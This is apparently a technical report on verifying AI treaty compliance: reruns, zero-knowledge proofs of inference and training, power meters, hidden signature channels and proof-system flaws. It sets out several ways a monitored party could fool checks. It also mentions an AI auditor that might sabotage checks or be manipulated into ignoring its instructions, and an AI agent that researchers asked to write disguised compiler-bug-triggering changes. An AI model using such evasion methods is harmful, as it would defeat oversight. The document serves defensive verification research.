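If the record contains "Lisbon", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01, but it could not explain the gap for "Madrid". One token is rarely conclusive, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest runs.

In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect when an operator had substituted a version of the model that was cheaper to run because its weights were rounded to 4 bits. With 300 tokens, a batch from the rounded version had a higher average gap than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. The test was less sensitive when honest operators might be using either of two types of chip. For one model, a small change in how randomly tokens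 were chosen was then hard to detect.

A variant compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the same substitution. However, such checks show only that the model could have processed the text. An operator can write text that the model would never generate, run it through the model and record matching internal values.

Some cheating is still possible even with the shared seed. If the two totals are as close as they are in the earlier example, DiFR would accept the smuggler's swap of "Porto" for "Lisbon" as a rounding difference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker could use such choices to sneak out a model's weights, and how to limit the amount that gets through.

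### The claim that reruns can match exactly

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this variation is not random. Cankaya ran two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on Nvidia chips. The outputs matched to the last bit across runs with the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). Most of these settings stay fixed while a model is in service. The batch size changes constantly, but the operator can record it as one extra number for each forward pass.

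With those details, the verifying party could demand an exact match, and it would not need the same chip to check for one. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and he tested it on a complete forward pass through a small language model. The rounding errors would then count as evidence, since they depend on the hardware and software used. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* reports identifying the type of chip from numerical patterns in a model's outputs with 84–100% accuracy, given full access to the model.

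Cankaya's own tests include one exception. Some programs let several parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish, and the order differs from run to run. He traced the problem to one component that handles compressed models, and the problem disappeared when he used a different component. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input, of which 16 matched the first run token for token and four did not. The cause could have been a component like the one Cankaya found, or a setting that changed unnoticed. Either way, the parties would have to test each new piece of software before treating a mismatch as a violation.

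Exact matching can also miss an undeclared request that an operator slips into a batch, which Cankaya worries about. An extra request normally changes the rounding, but when his models were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size had no effect on the output. An extra request would then have to be detected from the power accounts or the network traffic.

Other projects change the software so that fewer details affect the output. *EigenAI* (2026) gave identical results on chips of the same type even when the batch size varied by 20%, and inference ran only 1.8% slower. No results matched between two different types, an A100 and an H100. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which need no rounding when the chip adds them. It produced the same output on two families of processor, but its published speed tests compare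 it with a slower version of itself rather than with ordinary AI software. If such methods become practical for large models, each state could rerun the work on processors of its own choice.

### Rules that a program can apply

Outside software is well suited to checking limits on power, on the number of operations, or on which models an operator may run. To check a list of approved models, the parties can store a hash of each model's weights and use a rerun to test whether the recorded answer came from one of them. If the runs give different results, the two sides can trace the difference to a particular step, as they did with the 40-second gap in the meter readings.

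The definitions can still cause trouble. An agreement that limits "training" has to specify whether the term covers LoRA, which changes only a few weights, or a decoy that computes an update and discards it. A classifier also needs a threshold. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator would want to catch every training run and would accept more false alarms, while a company that rents out chips would want fewer of its customers flagged. Both can see the threshold if the software is readable, but they still have to agree on it. A precise rule also may not achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that even if everyone can verify that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, a separate analysis has to show whether such a limit addresses the danger.

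### Rules that need interpretation

A ban on using AI for cyberattacks is much harder to check from a signed record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that a model produces nearly the same chip activity when answering questions about sport as when answering questions about cybersecurity. Power readings and telemetry are therefore of little use, and exact re-execution shows only that the model gave the recorded answer. A person or an automated system has to read the question and the answer and judge what they were for.

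*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a gap between what cryptography can prove, such as that a certain program ran, and what people mean by their rules. It proposes to fill the gap with an AI auditor that reads the secret data inside a protected area of a chip and gives signed answers to true-or-false questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using AI similarly to screen a company's code for forbidden research. It warns that inspectors would have to make sure the reviewing AI was competent, was not sabotaging the checks and could not be manipulated into ignoring its instructions.

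Suppose the computers in the isolated room run an AI judge of this kind on a request to find a way into a company's servers. With the same seed and settings, every computer could return the same verdict, "forbidden use". The monitored party may reply that the company had hired someone to test its defences. Both sides can read the judge's code and weights, but reading billions of numbers would not show them why it treated one request as an attack and another as a test. Comparing the runs step by step would not settle the dispute either, because the runs were identical.

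The monitored party also has its own copy of the judge, so it can privately try different wordings until one passes. The parties could agree on example cases beforehand and refer doubtful cases to human inspectors. But the inspectors would then have to read the customer's request, which the isolated room was built to prevent.

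## What proofs and re-execution cost at the scale of a data centre

Checking all of a data centre's answers by running the model again would take a second data centre of about the same size, and generating a proof for each answer would take dozens. Both methods therefore have to rely on a sample of the answers.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false, perhaps because an undeclared model wrote those answers. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifying party picks *n* records independently, they are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

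```
chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifying party checks 3,000 records, the chance that it finds no false ones is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This chance does not depend on the size of the site, so 3,000 checks work as well on ten trillion records as on ten million. If false records are ten times rarer, the same chance of finding one requires about ten times as many checks.

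A rate of 0.1% is strict enough for some purposes. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, an operator who diverted 0.1% of the capacity would need more than three years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. But records differ in size, and the operator could put all the banned work into a few very large requests. The parties can prevent this by randomly sampling tokens instead of requests and checking the request each token belongs to.

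Sampling will almost certainly miss very rare events. If one request in a billion asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a three-in-a-million chance of including one.

The formula also assumes that the monitored party committed to every record before the draw. Otherwise it could omit or correct false records once it knew which records the verifying party had picked. The network tap's hashes provide this commitment for everything that crosses the cable. The draw must also be unpredictable, which the coin-tossing scheme can ensure.

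Each check also has to be reliable. If checks miss half of the false records they examine, 3,000 checks have only a 78% chance of finding one. Hardware faults can also make honest records fail. If this happens to one honest record in 1,000, an honest data centre can expect three failures in 3,000 checks, so a single failure no longer shows that anyone cheated.

### Proofs of what a model wrote

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to make a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, according to Solberg's (2026) comparison in *Sable*. At that rate, 3,000 proofs take about 28 days on one A100, or 6.7 hours on 100. Polyhedra (2025), which sells proof software, claimed 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on a single processor core.

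Two much faster systems came out in November 2026. Solberg's Sable proves every token of a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which is meant to let customers check which model answered them. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then supplies a proof with each reply.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
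| Parameters | 13 billion | 32.5 billion | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Tokens per proof | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Processor | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Time per proof | 803 seconds | 92.5 seconds | 9.3 seconds, in batches of 24 |
| 3,000 proofs on one processor | 28 days | 3.2 days | 7.7 hours |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

These are measured times for complete models, unlike some figures in this field. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, labels its larger timings for graphics processors as projections from tests of smaller models on ordinary processors. The three systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply, although Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed.

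At public rental prices, one Sable proof costs 6.4 cents, so 3,000 would cost about $190. They would take 77 processor-hours, or about 0.001% of the monthly capacity of a 10,000-chip data centre. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to proving samples of this size.

Proving every computation in a data centre is still impractical. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), making the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the same model with ordinary software. At that rate, a data centre would need at least 70 chips making proofs for every chip serving customers. Specialised chips might reduce that number, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) warns that speeding up one part of the calculation helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time.

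Checking a proof doesn't require AI chips. It takes 21 seconds on one processor thread for FlashProve and 19 seconds on one core for Sable. FlashProve's checker still takes 17 seconds with 24 threads, so it is faster to run 24 checks at once, each on one thread. If the machine has enough memory, it can then check 3,000 proofs in about 45 minutes.

Text length is a tighter limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Sable handled 16,384 tokens in just under seven minutes but ran out of memory at 32,000. Long texts are difficult partly because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

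Neither system yet proves everything a treaty needs. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. At 3,000 proofs a month, that would take about seven months. FlashProve hides the weights, but its checker needs the question and the reply, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains. This works for a customer, who already has both, but a verifying party that must not read customers' messages would need a proof that also hides the text and shows that it matches the tap's hash.

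These gaps matter less if the parties only want to know which model is running. An inspector could send its own questions and demand a proof with each reply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. But the operator could still run another model for everyone else, so proofs about the inspector's own questions do not verify the rest of the record.

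### Why floating-point arithmetic is awkward to prove

AI chips normally calculate with floating-point numbers and round after each step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Proof systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so the order makes no difference and a single equation can cover a sum of thousands of products.

A proof of the floating-point version has to follow the order the chip used and show that the chip rounded correctly at every step. Each rounding needs its own equations to show that the discarded part was small enough, much as the rack program needed 17 binary digits to compare one reading with 100 kW. As a result, a sum that took one equation may take many thousands.

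Most systems avoid this by changing the model. Sable converts the weights and all intermediate results to whole numbers, computes each long sum exactly and rounds only the total. It checks the rounding, and functions that are hard to write as equations, by looking them up in a table of permitted values. A proof for 4,096 tokens still needs about 108 billion of these look-ups.

Using whole numbers also creates a risk, because a proof system checks only remainders after division by a prime. In the small example with the prime 23, the numbers 25 and 2 leave the same remainder, so a cheat could claim that a sum was 2 when it was really 25. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some of its sums can exceed 500 million. Solberg therefore had to show that no honest calculation exceeds the prime, and to add checks that catch dishonest ones.

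Sable's whole-number model differs slightly from the original. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. It scored 81.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%.

Small differences add up over a reply. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model and the original disagree on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply from the original would match the whole-number model's choices at every token less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the whole-number model's first choices, none matched at every position.

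A data centre that runs ordinary software therefore can't use these systems to prove its existing records. It would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers from the start. In Solberg's tests with 32 requests at a time, that version generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit format, so a data centre would need about a quarter more chips for the same output. The slowdown was larger for reading long prompts. Better software may narrow the gap, but for now the slowdown across all traffic would cost a data centre far more than producing 3,000 proofs.

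*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove replies from unmodified floating-point software. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who lists part of the argument for zero knowledge as unfinished. The main test took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Sable's.

### Running the samples again

Re-execution runs the model once more for each sample. Solberg's own software took 1.86 seconds to run the work that Sable proved in 92.5 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 samples take about an hour and a half on one processor, and each party's computer in Cankaya's isolated room would have to do the same work.

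A model normally generates one token after another, so long answers take more time. A checker that already has the answer can process all its tokens together, which is one reason the method in *TOPLOC* takes much less time than the original run. The method compares the new calculation with a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The AI chips in Cankaya's room can't process the answer's tokens together, because the room's small computers withhold the recorded answer from them.

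Cankaya's bit-exact reruns suggest that exact checks are feasible, although *VeriLLM* (2025) had earlier considered them infeasible. If exact matching also works for large models in service, re-execution has a considerable advantage over current proofs, because the data centre does not have to change its model or slow it down.

The main expense of re-execution is the shared room. Cankaya's ideal limit for the whole monitoring system, 1% of the price of the hardware, is more than €22.5 million for a data centre with 100,000 chips, though this would include the network taps, which proofs would also need. Compared with such sums, the difference between 1.86 and 92.5 seconds per sample hardly matters. The main choice is between the expense and risk of a shared room and the expense of running a model whose computations the parties can prove.

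A proof that takes less computation may offer a compromise. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the operator commit to all the intermediate results of a run and then reveal a few along randomly chosen paths. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the verifying party sees the revealed values, and a sample may miss an error that affects only a few intermediate results.

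### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also includes a backward pass and a weight update, and a large run has many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports a proving time of about 250 seconds per step for LoRA training of a model with 13 billion parameters.

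At that rate, proving 3,000 randomly chosen steps would take nearly nine days on one processor. Steps in a large training run would take longer to prove, because each one updates all the weights and covers far more text than the small batch of examples in each of these steps. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a complete run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run.

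Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well the finished model does on test questions instead. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves the model's results. The estimated proving time is 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens, with less than half a second to check the proof. The estimate adds up times from tests of the separate parts and does not come from a complete proof.

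Such a proof could support a rule about what a finished model can do, although a developer might train the model to do badly on that kind of question. It does not support a limit on training, because the same score could come from a small training run or an enormous one.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to prove parts of the training itself, using the floating-point arithmetic that the chips really perform. It would work roughly like this:

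1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the auditor's network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step at random, and the developer runs it again from stored weights.
4. The developer proves that the intermediate results match the earlier hashes, and that a random selection of the calculations in them is correct.

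The last step could make the proof practical because the proof maker has to prove only a sample of the billions of calculations involved. If a developer had replaced the declared training with something else, most of the numbers would be wrong and a small sample would show it. The sample would probably miss a change to only a few numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would slow training by about 2–10%, but only part of this rests on measurements.

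| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable slows it by 1.6–8.2% | Tests with a model of 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips |
| Hashing slows it by 0.5–1.5% | An estimate for improved software; the existing routine added 1.6–3.3% |
| Both together slow a run with 405 billion parameters by 2–10% | The two figures above, applied to a model almost 60 times larger |
| The method can prove runs with 100 billion to 1,000 billion parameters | A target that nobody has measured |
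| A usable prototype could be ready in about 36 months | An estimate, with 13 open problems still to solve |

With the existing hashing routine, the total would be about 3–12%. That would still be small, but it leaves out the computation needed to make the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues. The comparison is misleading because the Baker estimate includes proving the whole run, while the newer figure covers only the slowdown during training.

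Large runs also often split individual layers of a model between chips. The available settings that make this exactly repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64–89%, and the proposed replacement is still only a design. The first version also leaves out training spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning, and models that activate only part of their weights for each token, like the one FlashProve used.

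Storage limits which training steps an auditor can easily check. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. If the auditor picks an older step, the developer has to start from an earlier saved copy and repeat all the training in between. The auditor must therefore either challenge steps soon after they run or accept that some checks will take a lot of computation.

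The proposal makes a good case that proofs of sampled training steps are worth developing, but it does not show what one would cost.

### Proofs about a power meter

Proving a rule about power readings takes much less computation. The 72-hour rule for the rack covers four days, or 345,600 readings. Each reading needs about 40 equations, so the program has about 14 million in total, while a single Sable proof contains more than 100 billion table look-ups.

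The proof also has to show that the readings match the hashes that the meter signed. Solberg tested proofs for a common hash function, which processes data in steps of 64 bytes. Hashing the four daily files would take about 46,000 steps, and Solberg's program proved 65,536 in 0.16 seconds. A complete proof for one rack might therefore take a second or so on one graphics processor. This estimate combines figures for separate parts of the proof and leaves out the extra work of hiding the readings, which Sable does not yet do.

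The general version of the electricity-billing protocol would have needed about an hour for each day of readings, partly because it makes a separate proof for every reading. Even if the new estimate is ten times too low, one processor could prove the rule for 200 racks in just over half an hour a day. The monitored party could then prove it for every rack every day instead of sampling, so not even a single violation could be missed by falling outside the sample.

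## What must still be trusted when the analysis leaves the module

Moving the analysis out of the module can leave the parties with more to trust. In the rack meter, the 72-hour rule takes three lines of code. If the monitored party proves compliance instead, the verifying party has to rely on a proof system, often a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove the result of any program written for an ordinary type of processor. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a system contains hundreds of thousands of equations. The trusted base is therefore larger, but each party can run the added parts on its own computers, where it can test and replace them without opening a sealed box in someone else's building.

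The sensor, its key and its installation stay where they were, and every design depends on them.

### Readings that no program can correct

Suppose the meter's converter never outputs a reading above 99 kW. Over a week, a rack that draws 99 kW then produces exactly the same file as one that draws 140 kW, so neither an analysis of the file nor a proof about it can distinguish the two racks.

Software can correct some errors. If the meter always reads 10% low, someone who compares it with an accurate meter can divide the old readings by 0.9 and apply the rule again. But this works only if the error was constant, and a cheat would prefer an error that can be switched on and off.

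Both parties rely on the measurement, since a meter that reads high could lead to a false accusation. Hauck and colleagues regard a complete functional test as the strongest form of authentication where it is feasible. Such a test is fairly easy for a power meter, because engineers can pass a known current through the cable and compare the meter's readings with those of a reference instrument that both sides have checked. A test can still miss a hidden switch, so the parties also need to design the meter jointly and dismantle randomly chosen copies.

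The random choice of units needs protection too. Hauck and colleagues studied conjuring tricks, but they warn that the monitored party can also steer inspectors by ordinary means, such as a tight schedule or a unit that is easier to reach. People in a hurry consider fewer criteria, and they may not realise afterwards that they were influenced. With dice, the inspectors would not make the choice themselves. Hauck and colleagues recommend immediately sealing the chosen units with tamper-indicating seals.

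They also point out that an inspector's confidence in the whole system is the product of the confidence in each part. If five checks each deserve 95% confidence, the system deserves only about 77%.

Adding a second meter to the same cable would help more than adding another check on the first. The scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* lets each participant trust only the part it supplied, but it covers the signatures and assumes the instrument is accurate. The parties could extend the idea to the measurement by each supplying a meter and investigating if the readings differ by more than an agreed amount. The drawback is that the second meter is another device that might leak secrets.

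Even two good meters are useless if they are on the wrong cable or the rack has another source of power. The verifying party therefore has to trust the installation. Its inspectors can trace the cables, seal the connections and compare the racks' total power draw with the building's supply, but they have to return to check the seals. A network tap needs the same protection.

### What a stolen key allows

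A proof about the rack shows that the monitored party knows four files that match four signed commitments and satisfy the rule. With a copy of the meter's key, that party can make the statement true without using the meter:

1. It invents four files in which every reading is 80 kW.
2. It hashes each file with a random number, the meter number and the date.
3. It signs the hashes with the stolen key.
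4. It proves that the files match the hashes and satisfy the rule.

The proof system has worked correctly, because the statement is true. A better proof system or classifier would accept the same files. Every later proof from that meter is therefore worthless until someone discovers the theft and replaces the key.

The thief must also block the meter's genuine messages, or the verifying party will receive two different commitments for the same day. A monitored party that controls the outgoing cable can easily block them.

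Older records are safer if the verifying party receives each commitment on the day the meter makes it, which takes little extra effort. Once the verifying party has Monday's commitment, the monitored party can't use a key stolen on Tuesday to change Monday's file. If the monitored party instead kept all the commitments and delivered them once a year, it could use a key stolen in December to rewrite the whole year's records.

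The monitored party also relies on the key being secret. If the verifying party built the module and kept a copy of the key, it could sign a random number and claim that the meter had sent it as a commitment. The monitored party would have no file matching that number, so it could not produce a proof and would look guilty.

The parties can make the key harder to steal by generating it from both sides' random numbers (as in TRIS), using a module that erases the key when someone opens it, or requiring signatures from several units. If both sides can watch the whole line from the sensor to the receiver, they may not need a key.

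### Messages hidden in a signature

The monitored party can read everything in a message from the meter except the signature, which looks random. Simmons showed that a signature made with a freely chosen random number can carry a hidden message, and called this a subliminal channel.

Schnorr's scheme shows how it works. In the earlier example, the secret key was 7, the random number was 4, and the challenge and the response were both 3. A verifying party that kept a copy of the key can reverse the calculation:

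```
random number = response − challenge × secret
              = 3 − 3 × 7 = −18, which is 4 modulo 11
```

A rigged module can put a message where a signature's random number should be. If the module encrypts the message first, the monitored party sees only a valid signature that looks like any other. At today's common key sizes, the random number is about 32 bytes long, so one signature can carry an entire encryption key out of the building.

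A receiver without the signing key can still get a shorter message. The module tries different random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 tries.

Many current signature methods calculate the number from the key and the text instead of choosing it at random. This doesn't solve the problem, because the monitored party can't check the calculation without the key. The monitored party needs a method that allows only one valid signature for each text, such as some forms of RSA, an older signature method.

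In a toy version of RSA, a signature on the number 5 is valid if its cube leaves 5 when divided by 33. The only valid signature from 0 to 32 is 14, whose cube is 2,744. With full-size numbers, only the holder of the secret key can find the signature, but anyone can check it by cubing it. If the check succeeds, the monitored party knows that the module had no other signature to choose from. The module could still signal by delaying or withholding a message, so the monitored party should release messages on a fixed schedule and investigate gaps.

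The commitment also contains a random number, and a rigged module could try different ones until the hash carried a message. To prevent this, the monitored party could load a list of random numbers before both sides seal the module, then recompute every hash before letting it leave. It could also keep the module's output private and make its own commitments, as in the repaired billing protocol. The monitored party could similarly choose encryption keys inside the data centre to spell out a message, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two parties generate those keys with the coin-tossing scheme.

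If the verifying party receives the readings, they can carry more hidden data than the signature can. A rigged meter could hide a message in the last binary digit of each reading, for a total of 10,800 bytes a day. The monitored party can't check that digit against its own meter, because the two meters would differ slightly. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt would make them agree nearly all the time, so repeated differences would be noticeable. If only hashes leave the site, the readings stay there, along with anything hidden in them.

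### Missing equations

The proof maker does not have to be trusted, because the equations and the checking program are supposed to catch anything it does wrong. A flaw in the equations or the program is therefore serious. The monitored party owns the proof maker, has the most to gain from a false proof, and can study the software for as long as it likes.

In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 flaws in software for short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. They drew on audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers from 2018 to 2024. Of these flaws, 124 could let a false statement pass the check.

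| Where the flaw was | Number | Could let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for a particular program | 99 | 94 |
| The proof system itself | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding software | 13 | 11 |
| Translation of programs into equations | 6 | 2 |

In the survey, 95 of the 99 flaws in the equations came from constraints that were missing or too weak, so reviewers should look there first. The survey covers only flaws that someone found and published, so it doesn't show how common flaws are. Many of the flaws it covers had no demonstrated attack.

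One missing equation would be enough to hide that the rack had exceeded its limit. To mark a reading of 140,000 watts as below the 100,000-watt limit, the proof maker would have to write −40,000 in binary, which is impossible as long as every digit must be 0 or 1. If the programmers forgot the equation that checks the last digit, the proof maker could set that digit to −40,000 and all the others to 0. Every remaining equation would hold, so the rack could run at 140 kW for a month with each second marked as below 100 kW.

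Ordinary tests would not reveal the omission, because an honest computer always uses 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues describe a real case in which OpenVM, a zkVM, split a number into two parts without checking that the upper part was below 16. A dishonest proof maker could therefore replace 4,095 with 8,191 in a calculation.

Professional audits have missed such flaws. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs automatically and found 11 bugs in three of them. One of these bugs earned a $50,000 reward and was in a system that auditors had already examined. Wen and colleagues tested six zkVMs by altering the proof maker's intermediate numbers to see whether the equations still held. They found 14 more bugs, all since fixed, but their method detected only 25 of 37 known bugs, so a clean result doesn't rule out flaws.

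For the rack, the parties may do better without a zkVM. The program needs only about 40 equations for each reading, and they are the same every second. Engineers from both sides could read them all and perhaps prove mathematically that none is missing. They would have to write the equations by hand, the step where most of the flaws in the survey arose, but they would have far fewer equations to get right.

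### The checking program and the wording of the claim

Correct equations don't help if the checking program fails to apply them. *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, describes a checking program that used four numbers supplied by the proof maker without comparing them with commitments it already held. A dishonest proof maker could get around every equation, and on the live network could have created money from nothing. In *Unfaithful claims*, OtterSec reports that it found ways to make six different systems accept false results.

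The parties also have to agree on what the checking program should require. The rack proof covers four daily files, with their dates. If the checking program accepts any four dates, the monitored party can submit four quiet days from different weeks and truthfully prove that the limit was not broken on those days. Either the proof or the program around it has to check that the dates are consecutive. Some of the 13 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues found in surrounding software arose because the equations left a check to that software and nobody added it.

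Each party can write its own checking program, since the proof is just a file. The verifying party could also ask for two proofs of the same claim, made with unrelated proof systems, so that a cheat would need a flaw in both. The second proof would take the rack little extra work.

### Setup numbers and hashed challenges

Some proof systems need a set of public numbers, calculated once from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps the secrets can forge proofs. To prevent this, several participants usually contribute in turn, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys its secret. If both states take part, the verifying party needs to trust only itself.

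Someone still has to check that the setup was completed. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two cryptocurrency services whose operators had left out the last step, so their checking programs accepted forged proofs. In February 2026, an attacker took about $5,000 from one, in what zkSecurity calls the first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge system. Well-meaning hackers emptied the other, much larger service before a thief could. Chaliasos and colleagues note that some proof systems need no secret setup, although their proofs take longer to check. The delay hardly matters when each rack produces one proof per day.

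Another doubt concerns proofs that use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifying party's random challenge with a hash. The usual arguments for its security treat the hash function as completely random, which would make it impossible to write as a short program. A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) points out that real hash functions are short programs, and that the program being proved may contain the same hash function that generates the challenges. This could happen with the rack, where the proof must cover the hash that links each file to its commitment. The parties could avoid the overlap by choosing a different function for the challenges.

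*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that the doubt applies to a standard proof method used in practice. Whatever hash function the designers choose, someone can write a program for which a proof of a false statement passes the check. They could also take any program and write another that does exactly the same job but lets them prove any output they like. So it is not enough for both parties to agree on what the program computes, because the security of the proof also depends on the program's code.

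Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect practical attacks, because the programs involved are highly contrived. That is reassuring when neither side designed the program to cheat, but under a treaty, a state that wanted to cheat could offer a contrived program. The verifying party should therefore write the program itself or rewrite it from the agreed text.

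It could also send its own random challenges, perhaps generated with the help of a neutral state so that outsiders would find the record convincing too.

### From the source code to the running program

Both parties can read the analysis's source code to see which rule it applies, where the threshold lies and what happens when a reading is missing. But reading it doesn't tell them whether a particular computer is running that code. That depends on a compiler turning the source into machine instructions and on somebody loading the right file.

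Both parties have to know exactly which instructions ran if the analysis runs in a shared device or if they rely on a proof about a compiled program. This matters less when each party uses its own computer. If the verifying party applies the 72-hour rule to readings that both sides have, the monitored party can run the program too and dispute the result if its own answer differs, without inspecting the other side's machine.

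Each party can check that the compiled program matches the source by compiling the source itself, with the same compiler and settings, and comparing the hash of the result with the other side's. This works only if the compiler produces the same file every time, so the parties have to remove details such as the time of compilation. With a zkVM, the checking program identifies the compiled program by a short number. The verifying party should calculate that number from the source itself rather than accept it from the monitored party.

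Matching files show that both sides have the same instructions, but those instructions may not do what the source code specifies. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known bugs that make a compiler produce wrong instructions. Forty-eight of them gave a wrong output on SP1, a popular zkVM. In each case the proof would still have been valid, because it covers the compiled program, not the source code.

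Such compiler bugs rarely affect existing programs by accident. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs with faulty and corrected compilers. The compiled files were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons. In the rest, the programs either had the same code or gave the same results on every input tested.

Deliberate attacks were more successful. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write changes that looked like ordinary improvements and kept the source correct, but triggered a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In four cases the compiled program gave a wrong output, and in eight it failed on a valid input. One change to a program for editing signed photographs was supposed to save memory. At one setting, the program built with the faulty compiler left the picture unchanged but output it as the darkened version.

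A monitored party could propose a change like that to the analysis software. The verifying party's reviewers would find nothing wrong with it, because the source would be correct. Tan and colleagues advise projects to treat the compiler as part of the trusted base and track its known bugs. The parties could also compile the program with two unrelated compilers and run both versions on the same test readings.

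The parties get stronger protection if each writes its own program from the text of the agreement, in a different language. A compiler bug or a disguised change is then unlikely to affect both programs. If the verdicts differ, they can compare the intermediate results, as they did with the 40-second gap. Separate programs don't help if the text is wrong, or if both teams misunderstand it in the same way.

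### What each party can still check

In every design, the verifying party has to trust the sensor's measurement and installation, and the monitored party has to trust that the sensor leaks nothing beyond what that party agreed to release. Any signing key in the sensor matters to both parties. The table lists the additional trust each design requires.

| Where the verdict is reached | What else the verifying party must trust | What else the monitored party must trust | What they can check or replace after installation |
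|---|---|---|---|
| With the verifying party | Its own computer and analysis program | That the readings reveal no more than it expected | Both can replace the program and run it on old readings. Nobody can take back readings already sent |
| Inside the module | The module's processor and program | The same processor and program, which could accuse it falsely or leak the readings | They can dismantle copies, but a change means opening or replacing the module, and there may be no record to recheck |
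| In a proof by the monitored party | Its own checking program, the equations, the compiler and any setup numbers | Its own proof maker, and the proof system's ability to hide the readings | Each can replace its own software, and the monitored party can make new proofs from old files |
| In a jointly watched evaluation of samples | Its own tap and its own computer in the isolated room | Its own relay and computer, and the room's shielding | Each can replace its own equipment and inspect the passive parts, and they can examine old data again |

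When the analysis is done outside the module, a mistake in it can be corrected later. If researchers find a missing equation next year, the verifying party can demand new proofs about this year's files. Without that option, a forged proof might never be discovered, because the proof itself would show no sign of forgery. The agreement should therefore require the monitored party to keep its files for years.

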